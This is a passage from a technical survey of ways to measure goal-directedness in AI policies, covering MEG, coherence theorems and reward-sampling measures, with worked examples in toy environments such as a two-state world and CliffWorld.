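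The formula averages over the situations that the system actually meets, which creates a different weakness. For example, if a system in the two-state world always starts in A, "always stay" and "seek A" both get the top score on a utility function for being in A. MacDermott and colleagues add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the first state and so visit different parts of the environment.

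### Several decisions and an unknown utility

With more than one decision, checking every attainable utility separately would be slow, but in an MDP a single number $\beta$ indexes the model policies. For a single decision, the model chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the option's expected utility. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is uniform, large values make the best option nearly certain, and negative values favour the worst. For the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, $\beta$ is $\log 2$, which gives the two options weights of 2 and 1/2, and so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With several decisions, the utility in the exponent must also include the utility expected from later steps, which the standard soft value iteration algorithm computes backwards from the last step.

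Accuracy is a concave function of $\beta$, so it has a single peak, where the policy and the model collect the same expected utility. The best $\beta$ is therefore higher than the current one if the tested policy collects more expected utility than the model, and lower if it collects less.

Often the utility function is unknown. For example, one might suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MEG is then the highest score over a class of utility functions. The algorithm represents this class as a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters along with $\beta$. It can get stuck at a local maximum, so in general it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

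### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, the windy gridworld from the start of the report. It has 4 rows and 10 columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. The wind blows towards the cliff, so moving close to it is risky. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else. For each policy, they computed one score for the environment's own reward (known utility) and another for the best utility function a search could find (unknown utility). The search covered functions of the current square, represented by a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

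One of the two experiments made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three or four, and scored a policy that was optimal for each version. The unknown-utility scores are means over several runs, because each run starts from a random network.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
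| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score falls as the goal grows to three squares, then rises from 16.8 to 18.9. The calculation has no random element, so the rise is not noise. MacDermott and colleagues say that the score falls as the task gets easier, as expected from a comparison with chance, since more policies do well when the goal is larger. With only four goal sizes, one exception is enough to make the relationship between ease and score look less simple than they suggest.

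With one goal square, the search scores 34.3, lower than the known reward's 37.8. The known reward depends only on the square, so the network should be able to represent it, at least approximately, and the highest score over the whole class should be about 37.8 or more. The search has evidently missed the best function by a few points. The other unknown-utility scores are also lower bounds and could be too low by similar amounts. They differ by at most 3.3, so they don't establish a trend across goal sizes.

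With two or more goal squares, the search finds a utility function that scores 10 to 17 points higher than the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to the optimal policy always heading for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares fits the policy as well as the full reward does, but fewer policies do well on it, so it gets a higher score. Their maps of where the policy spends its time support this, since with four goal squares the policy consistently heads for the same part of the region. The search therefore finds a narrower goal than the one they used to derive the policy, which was to be optimal for the whole region.

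Rajcic and Søgaard ask how any measure could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain number of minutes. For a player who does both, MEG will usually score the second goal higher, because fewer ways of playing achieve it.

The other experiment used ε-greedy policies to vary how good the policy was. An ε-greedy policy takes a random action a fraction ε of the time and the best action otherwise.

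| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the policy gets more random, though the known-utility score rises slightly at the end, from 0.001 to 0.008. This may be because MEG counts avoiding the goal, as well as pursuing it, as evidence of goal-directedness. If there are four moves and the random cases use only the three that are not best, a policy with ε = 0.9 chooses the best move 10% of the time, compared with 25% for a uniform guess.

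The first row is harder to reconcile with the idea of measuring goals. An optimal policy scores at least 16.8 on the reward it is optimal for, whatever the size of the goal, but a policy that goes wrong a tenth of the time scores 2.4. The cliff probably explains most of this drop. The best model has to collect the same expected reward as the tested policy, and a policy that sometimes steps off a cliff does not collect much. The matching model therefore has a low $\beta$, so it acts more randomly in every state and poorly predicts the nine steps in ten where the policy acts correctly. The model also gives lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward than to those that lose less, whereas an ε-greedy policy makes both equally often.

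The searched utility function avoids this problem because it can leave out the cliff. It scores 26.1, about eleven times as much as the reward that the slightly noisy policy was meant to maximise. An observer would conclude from the known-utility score alone that the policy has little to do with the goal, but from the search result alone that it is strongly goal-directed, though possibly towards something else.

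### Separating clumsiness from indifference

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures such as MEG often equate goal-directedness with task performance, which may say more about what a system can do than about what it is trying to do. Tom Everitt is also one of the creators of MEG. The later measure keeps the random baseline but changes what full marks mean:

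$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

$R_\pi$ is the system's return, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return from uniformly random actions, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the return the system would get by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means the system does as well as it can, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its capabilities.

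The researchers estimate a model's capabilities from subtasks. In one task, a language model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers first measure the model's errors when it only has to estimate a block's height. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The random baseline stacks two blocks at random. Most of the models they tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1, the simulated builder's score, often because they took fewer measurements than they did when measuring was the whole task.

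This ratio does less than MEG to discount easy rewards. A mouse that always finds cheese gets a ratio of 1 whether 19 doors have cheese behind them or only one does, while its MEG score is 0.05 with 19 doors and 3.0 with one. For an indifferent reward, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the ratio is undefined. These problems matter little to Everitt and colleagues, because they set the task and the reward themselves instead of running a search that could turn up a trivial reward.

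*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also fixes the goal. One of its scores is the fraction of the agent's moves that are optimal, with no baseline for random behaviour. If the goal lies diagonally across an open grid, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so an agent that moves at random chooses an optimal move about half the time. It does so less often when walls leave only one good route. The study reports that the score falls as grids get larger and obstacles denser, but part of that fall could occur because random moves are also optimal less often.

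### Why a copied reward gets the highest score

Searching for the reward makes the second kind of trivial reward, the one copied from the policy, possible again. The table shows MEG scores in the two-state world when the system is equally likely to start in A or B and makes one decision.

| Reward | Seek A | Seek B | Always stay | Always move | Coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
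| For ending in A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For moving | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Best of the three | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Comparing a policy with random behaviour stops the zero reward from making every policy count as goal-directed, and it gives the coin toss a score of zero. But it doesn't rule out the reward for moving. "Always move" is the only optimal policy for that reward, so by the theorem on bounds it gets the highest possible MEG score. The same holds for every deterministic policy in every environment, because the copying rule from the previous section gives each one a reward for which it is the only optimal policy.

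The random baseline favours rewards copied from the policy. A reward gets more credit when fewer policies do well on it, and only the policy itself does fully well on a reward copied from a deterministic policy. There are often several equally good ways to reach an ordinary goal, and every tie lowers the score. For a mouse that always takes door 7, a utility function for cheese scores 0.05 if there is cheese behind 19 doors, while a utility function for door 7 scores 3.0.

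For policies with some randomness, the copied reward is the logarithmic one from the previous section. With $\beta = 1$, the model policy for this reward is the tested policy itself. No model can predict a policy better than the policy's own probabilities do, so no other reward can score higher. If the search covers all rewards on states and actions, it follows that

$$\mathrm{MEG}(\pi) = \sum_D \log|D| - H(\pi),$$

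where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The unrestricted score is therefore the ceiling minus the randomness of the policy, and goals no longer play any part in it. The lopsided mouse goes up from 0.19 to 0.36, and the mouse that always goes left goes up from 0 to 0.69, the same as one that always finds the cheese. A system that moves with probability 3/4 in both places scores 0.13 for being a slightly biased coin.

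This error is familiar in statistics. Someone tosses a fair coin ten times, then proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence it did. This hypothesis makes the data 1,024 times more likely than chance does. The comparison with chance is correct, but it ignores the fact that the same person would have proposed a different hypothesis for each of the other 1,023 sequences. MEG takes the highest score over all the utility functions in the class and does not correct for the size of the search. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough, and that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. They avoid this by choosing which variables the utility function may depend on and leaving out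 the system's actions, as they did in CliffWorld by allowing only functions of the current square.

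## Allowing only rewards that depend on states

In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues search over all rewards that depend only on the current square, not on the move. This rules out the copied rewards seen so far, which reward the policy for its own actions. A state-based reward gives each state one number, which a system can collect only by being in that state, so an action matters only through the states it leads to.

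### Which policies can still be optimal

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's condition in a few lines. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if, in every state $s$, its action gives the highest value of

$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

The first term is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison. The policy's action only has to lead to states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. For all states at once, this condition is $(P_a - P_\pi)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \le 0$ for every action $a$. The zero reward satisfies this inequality trivially.

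If the reward could depend on the action, the first term would be $R(s,a)$. It would stay in the comparison between actions, and one could make it large enough to favour any action. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) explains that a state reward can only value the states the system visits, while a state-action reward can also distinguish actions immediately.

Take "always move" in the two-state world with $\gamma = 0.9$. Its only rival action is "stay", and the left side of the inequality works out to

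$$\frac{1}{1.9}\begin{pmatrix} R_A - R_B \\ R_B - R_A \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both entries must be at most 0, which is possible only if $R_A = R_B$. The other three policies are just as quick to check.

| Policy | Prefers from A | Prefers from B | Optimal if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seek A | A | A | $R_A \ge R_B$ |
| Seek B | B | B | $R_B \ge R_A$ |
| Always stay | A | B | $R_A = R_B$ |
| Always move | B | A | $R_A = R_B$ |

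"Always stay" goes to A from A and to B from B, although it could go to either place each time. "Always move" does the reverse. If one place were worth more, an optimal policy would go there from both places. Each of these policies is therefore optimal only if the places are worth the same, in which case every policy is optimal.

The restriction therefore has to be combined with the comparison with random behaviour. Equal rewards for A and B still depend only on states, so a measure that only checks whether a policy is optimal for some allowed reward would still accept all four policies. With both, "seek A" and "seek B" get the top score and the other two policies score zero.

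Banning constant rewards would be enough in the two-state world, but not in general. Batra proves that the state rewards under which every action is optimal form a vector subspace, and that adding one of them to any other reward never changes which actions are optimal. In the two-state world, this subspace contains only the constants. But if we add an entrance hall from which both actions lead to A and to which the system never returns, a reward of 5 in the hall and 0 elsewhere is not constant, yet no action affects how much of it the system collects. Comparing policies with a random baseline excludes this reward because all policies do equally well on it.

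### The environment decides which policies drop out

"Always move" is excluded because of where its actions lead, and in another environment the same pair of actions may be a way of seeking A. The Gradient states Ng and Russell's condition only for a policy that takes action 1 in every state. This loses no generality, because one can rename the actions in each state so that the policy always takes action 1.

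Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) use this kind of relabelling to prove a theorem in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They fix a state-based reward that is not constant and draw the environment's transition probabilities uniformly at random. Every deterministic policy is then equally likely to be the only optimal one. The proof takes two policies and, wherever they choose different actions, swaps the effects of those actions. The second policy then produces the same state transitions in the new environment as the first did in the old one. The swap preserves volume, so the two policies must be optimal equally often.

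With two states, A and B, and two actions, each policy is the best way to pursue A in a quarter of environments. It is the best way to pursue B in another quarter, because pursuing B means taking the opposite action in each state. So a device that presses the same button everywhere, whatever the button does, is optimal for some non-constant state-based reward in half of all such environments. The restriction excludes two of the four policies in almost every one of these environments, but it has only an even chance of excluding a device without a goal.

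A second environment can distinguish the device from a system that seeks A. If the buttons swap their effects in B but not in A, the system that seeks A will press a different button in B, while the device will press the same one as before. Requiring one reward to fit the behaviour in both environments is therefore a stronger test than fitting a reward to each separately. Abel and colleagues similarly prove, for their wider class of rewards, that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits all of them.

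### Wentworth's toy coherence theorem

John Wentworth and David Lorell go further in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* and put value only on the state at a fixed final time $T$. The environment is deterministic, and the policy may depend on the time as well as the state. They prove that some policies cannot be optimal for any values on the final state, unless all final states have the same value.

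The proof uses a policy that always stays put in a world where the system can get from any state to any other in one step. For staying to be optimal everywhere, each state must be at least as valuable as every other, so all states are worth the same. "Always stay" in the two-state world is the smallest case.

The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state at an earlier time is the value of the best final state that the system can still reach from it:

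$$V(s, t) = \max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V(s', t+1).$$

A policy is optimal exactly when it always steps to a state with the highest value among those it can step to. Suppose two different states both offer a choice between X and Y, and the policy picks X from one and Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, X must be worth at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as X, so they are worth the same. The final states that the policy reaches from X and from Y must then also be worth the same. If such equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value.

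The converse also holds. If the chain leaves the final states in two or more groups, the policy's choices between groups cannot form a cycle, because a cycle would have merged the groups. We can therefore number the groups in order and use the numbers as values. The policy is optimal for those values, so the policies that fail are exactly those whose conflicting choices connect every final state.

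How many policies this restriction excludes depends on the test they must pass. Suppose there are ten places and ten actions, and each action takes the system to one particular place from anywhere. There are $10^{10}$ deterministic policies that ignore time. If a policy only has to be optimal for some non-uniform values, it passes whenever there is a place it never goes to, because we can give that place a lower value and the rest equal values. Only the policies that go to a different place from each starting place fail. There are $10!$, or 3,628,800, of these, about 0.04% of the total. If a policy must instead be the only optimal one, just ten pass, the ones that go to the same place from everywhere.

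Most of the policies in between avoid one or more places and otherwise follow no pattern. Measuring them against a random baseline gives sensible scores. For a reward that penalises only the tenth place, a policy that never goes there has a MEG score of $\log 10 - \log 9$, or about 0.1 per decision. A policy that always goes to the same place scores 2.3 for seeking it. The theorem would treat the two alike because it gives only a yes or no answer.

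Because only the final state is valued, the theorem also puts little constraint on earlier steps. In the two-state world, a system that wanders for nine steps and moves to A on the tenth is optimal for ending in A, since it could reach A from either state. A time-dependent policy passes if its last step follows "seek A" or "seek B", so half of all such policies pass, regardless of the run's length. MEG would give the wandering system 0.69 for its one useful decision, out of a possible 6.9 for ten.

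Wentworth uses the theorem to answer the criticism that anything can be modelled as maximising some utility function. He thinks people who make this criticism usually don't know what coherence is about, though he says Shah knew the point was misleading on its own and was using it to make a different one. In his view, coherence is about whether a system maximises utility "over some specific stuff", which in the theorem is the final state. The interesting decisions are those the system makes early on to influence something far away in time.

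He compares this to electric fields. The right arrangement of charges can produce any field, so we can't rule any field out. In a vacuum, the possible fields are much more limited, and we can rule some out without knowing where the charges are. Rewards correspond to charges. If rewards can appear at every step, we can choose them to match the policy, so no policy is ruled out.

A commenter under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objects that the theorem assumes much of what coherence theorems normally set out to prove. Those theorems usually start from preferences and derive a utility function over outcomes, whereas this one starts with values on outcomes. The commenter accepts that restricting what utility may range over makes the claim substantive, but sees no argument that a superintelligent system would maximise utility over that particular set of things. Wentworth answers the second point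 by considering what the system influences rather than what it prefers. He argues that a system that carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it maximises utility over something far away, and that this needs only a notion of distance in space and time. The commenter is not convinced, because one can observe a system's distant effects afterwards and then describe the world so that those effects count as the goal.

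The first complaint matters less for a goal-directedness measure, which has to assume some form of reward anyway. The second is more serious and applies to every state-based measure, since the list of states has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour under test.

The theorem also assumes no uncertainty. According to Wentworth, random transitions would be easy to add, but uncertainty about the current state breaks the proof, because a value function over earlier states then no longer makes sense. Approximate optimality is easier to handle. If the policy only has to come within $\epsilon$ of the best value, conflicting choices between X and Y show that their values differ by at most $\epsilon$ rather than that they are equal.

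### The Bellman equation without an immediate payoff

Wentworth made a similar proposal in the comments under *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, a post by Dylan Xu and Richard Ngo. Their measure scores a policy by how likely it is to come from drawing a reward at random and then optimising it. Wentworth suggested a local check that needs no random draws. It uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the states that follow. In its usual form, leaving out the discount factor, the equation is

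$$V(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big).$$

If the system cares only about something in the far future, the payoff $r(s,a)$ is zero for now, and the equation shrinks to

$$V(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big].$$

One can then ask whether any assignment of values to states satisfies the shorter equation and agrees with the policy's choices.

Xu and Ngo replied that their measure starts with a policy and an environment without rewards, and that some value function consistent with both the policy and the Bellman equation always exists. Wentworth answered that this is true only of the longer equation, because its payoff term can take whatever value makes the equation hold. His counterexample is "always move". The policy leaves A for B when it could have stayed, which implies that B is worth more than A, but it also leaves B for A, which implies the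 reverse. No values satisfy both requirements unless we read the choices as indifference between A and B, which he would exclude with a separate condition.

They accepted the point and proposed drawing a boundary around a part of the environment where nothing pays, so that only leaving it earns a reward. Each exit is a terminal state with its own reward. They suggested three checks on the policy's behaviour inside the boundary:

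- When it heads for an exit, does it take the shortest path?
- For any two exits, is there a number $k$ such that it always goes to one unless the other is at least $k$ steps closer?
- Do these pairwise preferences rank all the exits?

The number $k$ is easy to interpret if rewards shrink with time. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and two exits are worth 1 and 0.8, the first is still worth more when it is two steps further away, because $0.9^2 = 0.81$, but not when it is three steps further away, because $0.9^3 = 0.729$. So $k$ is 3. As Xu and Ngo point out, going to different exits from different starting points is not a sign of incoherence, since the exits may be about equally good.

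They added in passing that rewarding only self-loops, actions that leave the system where it is, would be equivalent for deterministic policies. In the two-state world, this changes the verdict on "always stay". Suppose staying earns a reward of 1 in both A and B. "Always stay" is then worth 10 from either state, while "seek A" is worth only 9 from B because it uses a step to move. "Always stay" is therefore the only optimal policy, and it also passes their checks, since it always takes the nearest exit.

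The reward for staying is the one copied from the policy "always stay". It is allowed because every state in this small world has a self-loop, which makes every state an exit and leaves no part of the world without rewards. When asked in the comments on his theorem whether it covers rewards at intermediate times, Wentworth allowed for a few, but said that there has to be plenty of "empty space" between them for the theorem to have any substance.

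### How actions get back in

Confining the reward to states works only if the states contain no record of what the system did. Suppose we redescribe the two-state world, without changing the system or the places, so that each state consists of the place and the last action. There are now four states instead of two, and a reward of 1 for every state in which the last action was "move" depends only on the state. "Always move" is the only policy that receives this reward at every step after the start. A reward for states in which the last action was "stay" does the same for "always stay".

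States often record something about past actions. A moving robot's state usually includes its velocity, which is needed to predict its next position, so a reward for non-zero velocity is a reward for moving. For a language model, the natural state is the text so far, which includes everything the model has already written.

A commenter on Wentworth's theorem describes a case with two doors and two prize rooms. If only the room matters and both rooms are available from either door, no coherent policy goes to Room A after entering by the front door and to Room B after entering by the side door. If the state includes the route, "Room A by the front door" and "Room A by the side door" are different final states, so a reward for having gone straight ahead can make that policy optimal. The proof needs different paths to lead to the same state, so that the policy faces the same choice twice, and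 this never happens when each state contains its own history.

Another commenter found a related gap. If the system always starts in the same place and the paths branch like a tree, only one path leads to each final state, so every path is the best way to reach its final state. Wentworth agreed that this is technically correct.

The real world could in principle be like this, because the laws of physics, on the standard account, never destroy information. A preference about conduct, such as never using one's little finger, is then equivalent to some absurdly complicated preference about the position and speed of air molecules decades later. The commenter who raised this calls it an irrelevant technicality, because many different routes lead to the same result as far as anybody can measure. For example, someone who cares only about what a ledger reads in 2050 can do as they like for 25 years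 and then break into the ledger and change it. If nobody could ever tamper with the ledger, the commenter would say that the person really cares about the whole sequence of events and that the ledger is just how they implement that preference.

Wentworth replied that the theorem assumes an agent that sees the whole state at every step, and no real agent sees every molecule. This is a fair comment on the theorem, but a measure of goal-directedness uses the designer's description of the state, which may well be more detailed than what the system can perceive.

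If the reward can also depend on the time step, it can again be chosen to fit the policy. Suppose the system starts in A at step 0, and the reward is 1 for being in B at odd steps and 1 for being in A at even steps. "Always move" then collects 1 at every step, and any departure from it earns less, so its MEG score from this start is the highest possible. Time-dependent utility can also defend the standard example of irrational choice, a person who loses money by repeatedly paying to swap item A for B, B for C and C for A. If their utility depends on the date, they may have wanted each item exactly when they had it.

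Requiring a policy to be optimal from every starting state prevents this, at least in the two-state world. A system that starts in B and always moves is in A at odd steps and in B at even steps, so it collects nothing. For "always move" to be optimal from both states at every time, A and B must be worth the same at each later step, so the reward again doesn't distinguish between policies. A test that always starts the system in the same state doesn't prevent this.

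Even that protection is lost if the reward may depend on the whole sequence of states. For example, giving a reward of 1 whenever the last two places differ rewards moving from any starting place, without referring to actions. More generally, in a deterministic environment where different actions in the same state lead to different next states, the sequence of states reveals every action, so any reward on actions can be rewritten exactly as a reward on pairs of consecutive states.

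Randomness hides some of this. Batra gives the formula for turning a reward on transitions into one on actions, which is to average over where the action may lead. If the reward can see only the current and next state, this is

$$\bar r(s, a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, r(s, s').$$

Suppose that, besides "left" and "right", a system can "drift", which takes it left or right with equal probability. The average reward for drifting is halfway between the rewards for left and right, so no reward on pairs of states can make drifting better than both, whereas a reward on actions can. In the windy gridworld, the wind also makes it harder to infer the moves from the states, but two moves with different odds of ending in each square can usually still be told apart.

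### A watchman whose goal the restriction excludes

Suppose a watchman patrols two rooms, A and B, and wants neither to go unvisited for more than one step at a time. He can only do this by switching rooms at every step. Almost everyone would agree that he has a goal, but no reward that depends only on the state, here the room he is in, can express it. A higher reward for A would keep him in A, a higher reward for B would keep him in B, and equal rewards would give him no reason to move.

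Suppose a watchman alternates between rooms A and B and is equally likely to start in either. MEG gives him 0 for every state-based reward, meaning that his perfectly regular patrol gives no evidence of a goal. At each step he has an even chance of being in either room, and so does a watchman who tosses a coin to decide whether to move. Their expected rewards are equal whatever reward each room gives, so the best model of the patrol is the coin toss.

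Allowing rewards for moving would give the watchman the top score in this building, but for the wrong goal. If there were a third room, C, beyond B, a watchman rewarded for moving could go back and forth between A and B forever without looking into C. The right reward would be a penalty whenever a room has gone unvisited for too long, so the state must record when he was last in each room.

In the two-room building, such a record shows whether the watchman has just moved, so including it in the state also allows a reward for staying. A stone follows the policy "always stay", since it remains wherever somebody puts it. Neither the stone nor the watchman counts as goal-directed if the state is only the current place, but both do if it includes the record. Whether there is any reason to prefer one description of the state, other than wanting to get these two cases right, is a separate problem.

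Abel and colleagues show that patrols are not an isolated case. They study three kinds of task that a designer might want to convey to a learning system through rewards: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they prove that no reward can convey some of the tasks. Their rewards may depend on actions and next states too, so a state-based reward cannot convey these tasks either.

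One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. If all four are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every square, so any policy that mixes directions is optimal too. The task requires the choices in different squares to match, and a reward assigned to each step separately cannot impose that requirement, even though keeping to one direction is an ordinary aim.

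To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They used linear programming to check whether a reward existed that made exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly all settings, some sets had no such reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the policies in a set became more different from one another. They warn that such trends may depend on the environments they used.

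Accepting policies that are only close to optimal helps a little. Suppose that every policy in the two-state world is acceptable except "always move". If the other three tie for best, "always move" ties with them, so no reward makes exactly those three optimal. But a reward of 1 for staying gives the three acceptable policies values of at least 9 from either state and gives "always move" 0, a gap of 9. That reward depends on actions, though. Any reward that depends only on states gives "seek A" or "seek B" a value no higher than that of "always move" from some starting state.

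These limits depend on a fixed list of states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Abel et al., 2022) explicitly takes the environment's own state space as given, and its results concern rewards that use only that space. A designer who adds the walker's first direction to the state can reward the walker for keeping to it, just as adding a record of visits helps in the watchman's case.

Another way to gain expressive power is to use rewards with several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. This helps a designer who wants to convey a task. But a goal-directedness measure that searched over these rewards would again classify every deterministic policy as goal-directed, because they can characterise a set that contains just one policy, such as "always stay".

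## Sampling sparse rewards

One can exclude actions from the reward to keep out rewards copied from the policy, or allow every reward but draw them at random instead of searching for the best one. Random draws almost never produce a copied reward, so such rewards have little effect. In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu and Ngo compare how often a policy results from optimising a randomly drawn reward with how often it comes up when policies are drawn directly. Xu and Rivera developed the method further and tried it on larger systems.

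### Three ways to draw a policy

The method needs at least two ways of producing policies, one of them more goal-directed than the other. The two works define three.

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks an action at random for each state, so every deterministic policy is equally likely.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS) gives each transition a reward drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, then picks at random among the policies that are optimal for the result.
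- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) first draws a number $k$ between 1 and the number of transitions, gives random rewards to only $k$ transitions, leaves the rest at zero, and again picks an optimal policy.

The environments are deterministic, so a transition amounts to a choice of action in a state. The score of a policy $\pi_0$ is a ratio of probabilities, for example

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{URS})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{UPS})} = P(\pi_0 \mid \text{URS}) \times |\Pi|,$$

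where $|\Pi|$ is the number of deterministic policies. A score of 1 means that the policy is as likely to come from optimising a random reward as from choosing actions blindly.

This ratio cannot give every policy a high score. The probabilities under URS add up to 1, so the scores of all deterministic policies average 1, and one policy can score above 1 only if another scores below 1. An indifferent reward makes every policy optimal, so picking an optimal policy for it is the same as UPS. Drawing such a reward therefore only pulls scores towards 1. MEG takes a maximum over a class of rewards, which has no such limit, so a rich enough class gives every deterministic policy the top score.

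The ratio is hard to compute directly. In an environment with ten states and four actions, even a policy with a score of 100 appears only about once in 10,000 draws. Xu and Rivera add that a tiny change in one reward can greatly change the set of optimal policies. If two routes from A to B are equally good, a slight bonus on one makes every policy that takes the other suboptimal.

Their solution is to estimate the reverse probability. Toss a fair coin, draw a policy by URS on heads and by UPS on tails, and ask how likely it is that the coin came up heads, given the policy. By Bayes' rule, this probability is

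$$p = \frac{0.5\, P(\pi_0 \mid \text{URS})}{0.5\, P(\pi_0 \mid \text{URS}) + 0.5\, P(\pi_0 \mid \text{UPS})}.$$

The halves cancel. The probability of tails, $1-p$, has the same denominator with $P(\pi_0 \mid \text{UPS})$ on top, so dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{URS})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{UPS})} = G(\pi_0).$$

A classifier, a program trained to sort examples into classes, can learn to estimate $p$ from many labelled policies of both kinds. If it estimates a 0.8 probability that a policy came from URS, the score is 4. The derivation works for any two ways of drawing policies, so it also gives the ratio of USS to UPS, or of USS to URS. The ratio of USS to URS is meant to show how sparse a policy's rewards are, given that the policy is optimal for some reward function.

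URS is also useful as an intermediate step between USS and UPS. If USS policies are too easy to tell from random ones, the classifier's probabilities crowd towards 0 and 1, and the ratio of USS to UPS becomes numerically unstable. Multiplying the ratio of USS to URS by the ratio of URS to UPS avoids this problem.

### Random rewards in the two-state world

With four policies, we can work out the scores exactly. Suppose all four transitions get random rewards and the discount factor is close to 1, so that only the long-run average reward per step matters. "Seek A" earns the reward for staying in A, "seek B" earns the reward for staying in B, and "always move" earns the average of the two rewards for moving. "Always stay" earns the reward for staying wherever it starts, so it is optimal from both starting points only if the two staying rewards are equal, which has probability zero.

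Suppose the rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and "always move" has average reward $m$. It wins when both staying rewards are below $m$, which has probability $m^2$. The average of two uniform numbers has mean 1/2 and variance 1/24, so the expected value of $m^2$ is $1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24$. Multiplying by the number of policies, four, gives a score of 7/6. The two seekers split the remaining 17/24 equally, so each wins with probability 17/48 and scores 17/12.

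| Discount factor | Seek A | Seek B | Always stay | Always move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0.12 | 1.17 |
| Near 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.17 |

With a discount factor of 0, only the next reward matters. In any environment, the better action in each state is then independent of the better action in every other state, so all policies are equally likely. URS can distinguish policies only because the optimal action in one state depends on what the system will do in others.

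Xu and Rivera discuss the objection that a policy could score well while being "myopic", meaning that it pursues only immediate reward and so poses little danger. They answer with a loose argument that many policies share a myopic choice, so each one is unlikely to come up. The top row of the table gives a more exact answer, at least for systems that ignore the future entirely. They cannot score above 1 if the rewards come from the same short-sighted model.

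Sampling almost completely excludes "always stay" but does little to exclude "always move", which scores above 1, not far behind the seekers. The score falls from perfect under a search over all rewards to slightly better than chance under sampling.

### Sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity

A reward that singles out a twitching robot is convoluted, and such rewards should ideally count for less. Xu and Ngo propose that a reward with few non-zero entries is simpler than one with many, because there is less to specify. USS therefore draws sparse rewards more often than URS does, though on average about half of the transitions under USS still get a reward. In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu and Ngo mention favouring even lower values of $k$, but they are unsure of the most principled way to do so.

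The number of non-zero entries is a rough guide to simplicity. In an environment with ten states and four actions, the reward that gives 1 for each of a policy's own actions is non-zero on only 10 of 40 transitions. That is sparser than the average USS reward, but it matters little because USS would have to pick exactly those ten transitions and give all of them positive rewards. Even when $k$ is 10, the chance of this is less than one in 800 billion. Random drawing is therefore the main reason USS rarely samples such rewards, and sparsity contributes very little.

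The count of nonzero rewards also depends on where zero is. If runs never end, a reward of 1 on 39 transitions and 0 on the fortieth leads to the same optimal policies as a reward of −1 on the fortieth and 0 elsewhere. The first reward is almost as dense as possible and the second is as sparse as possible, yet they express the same goal.

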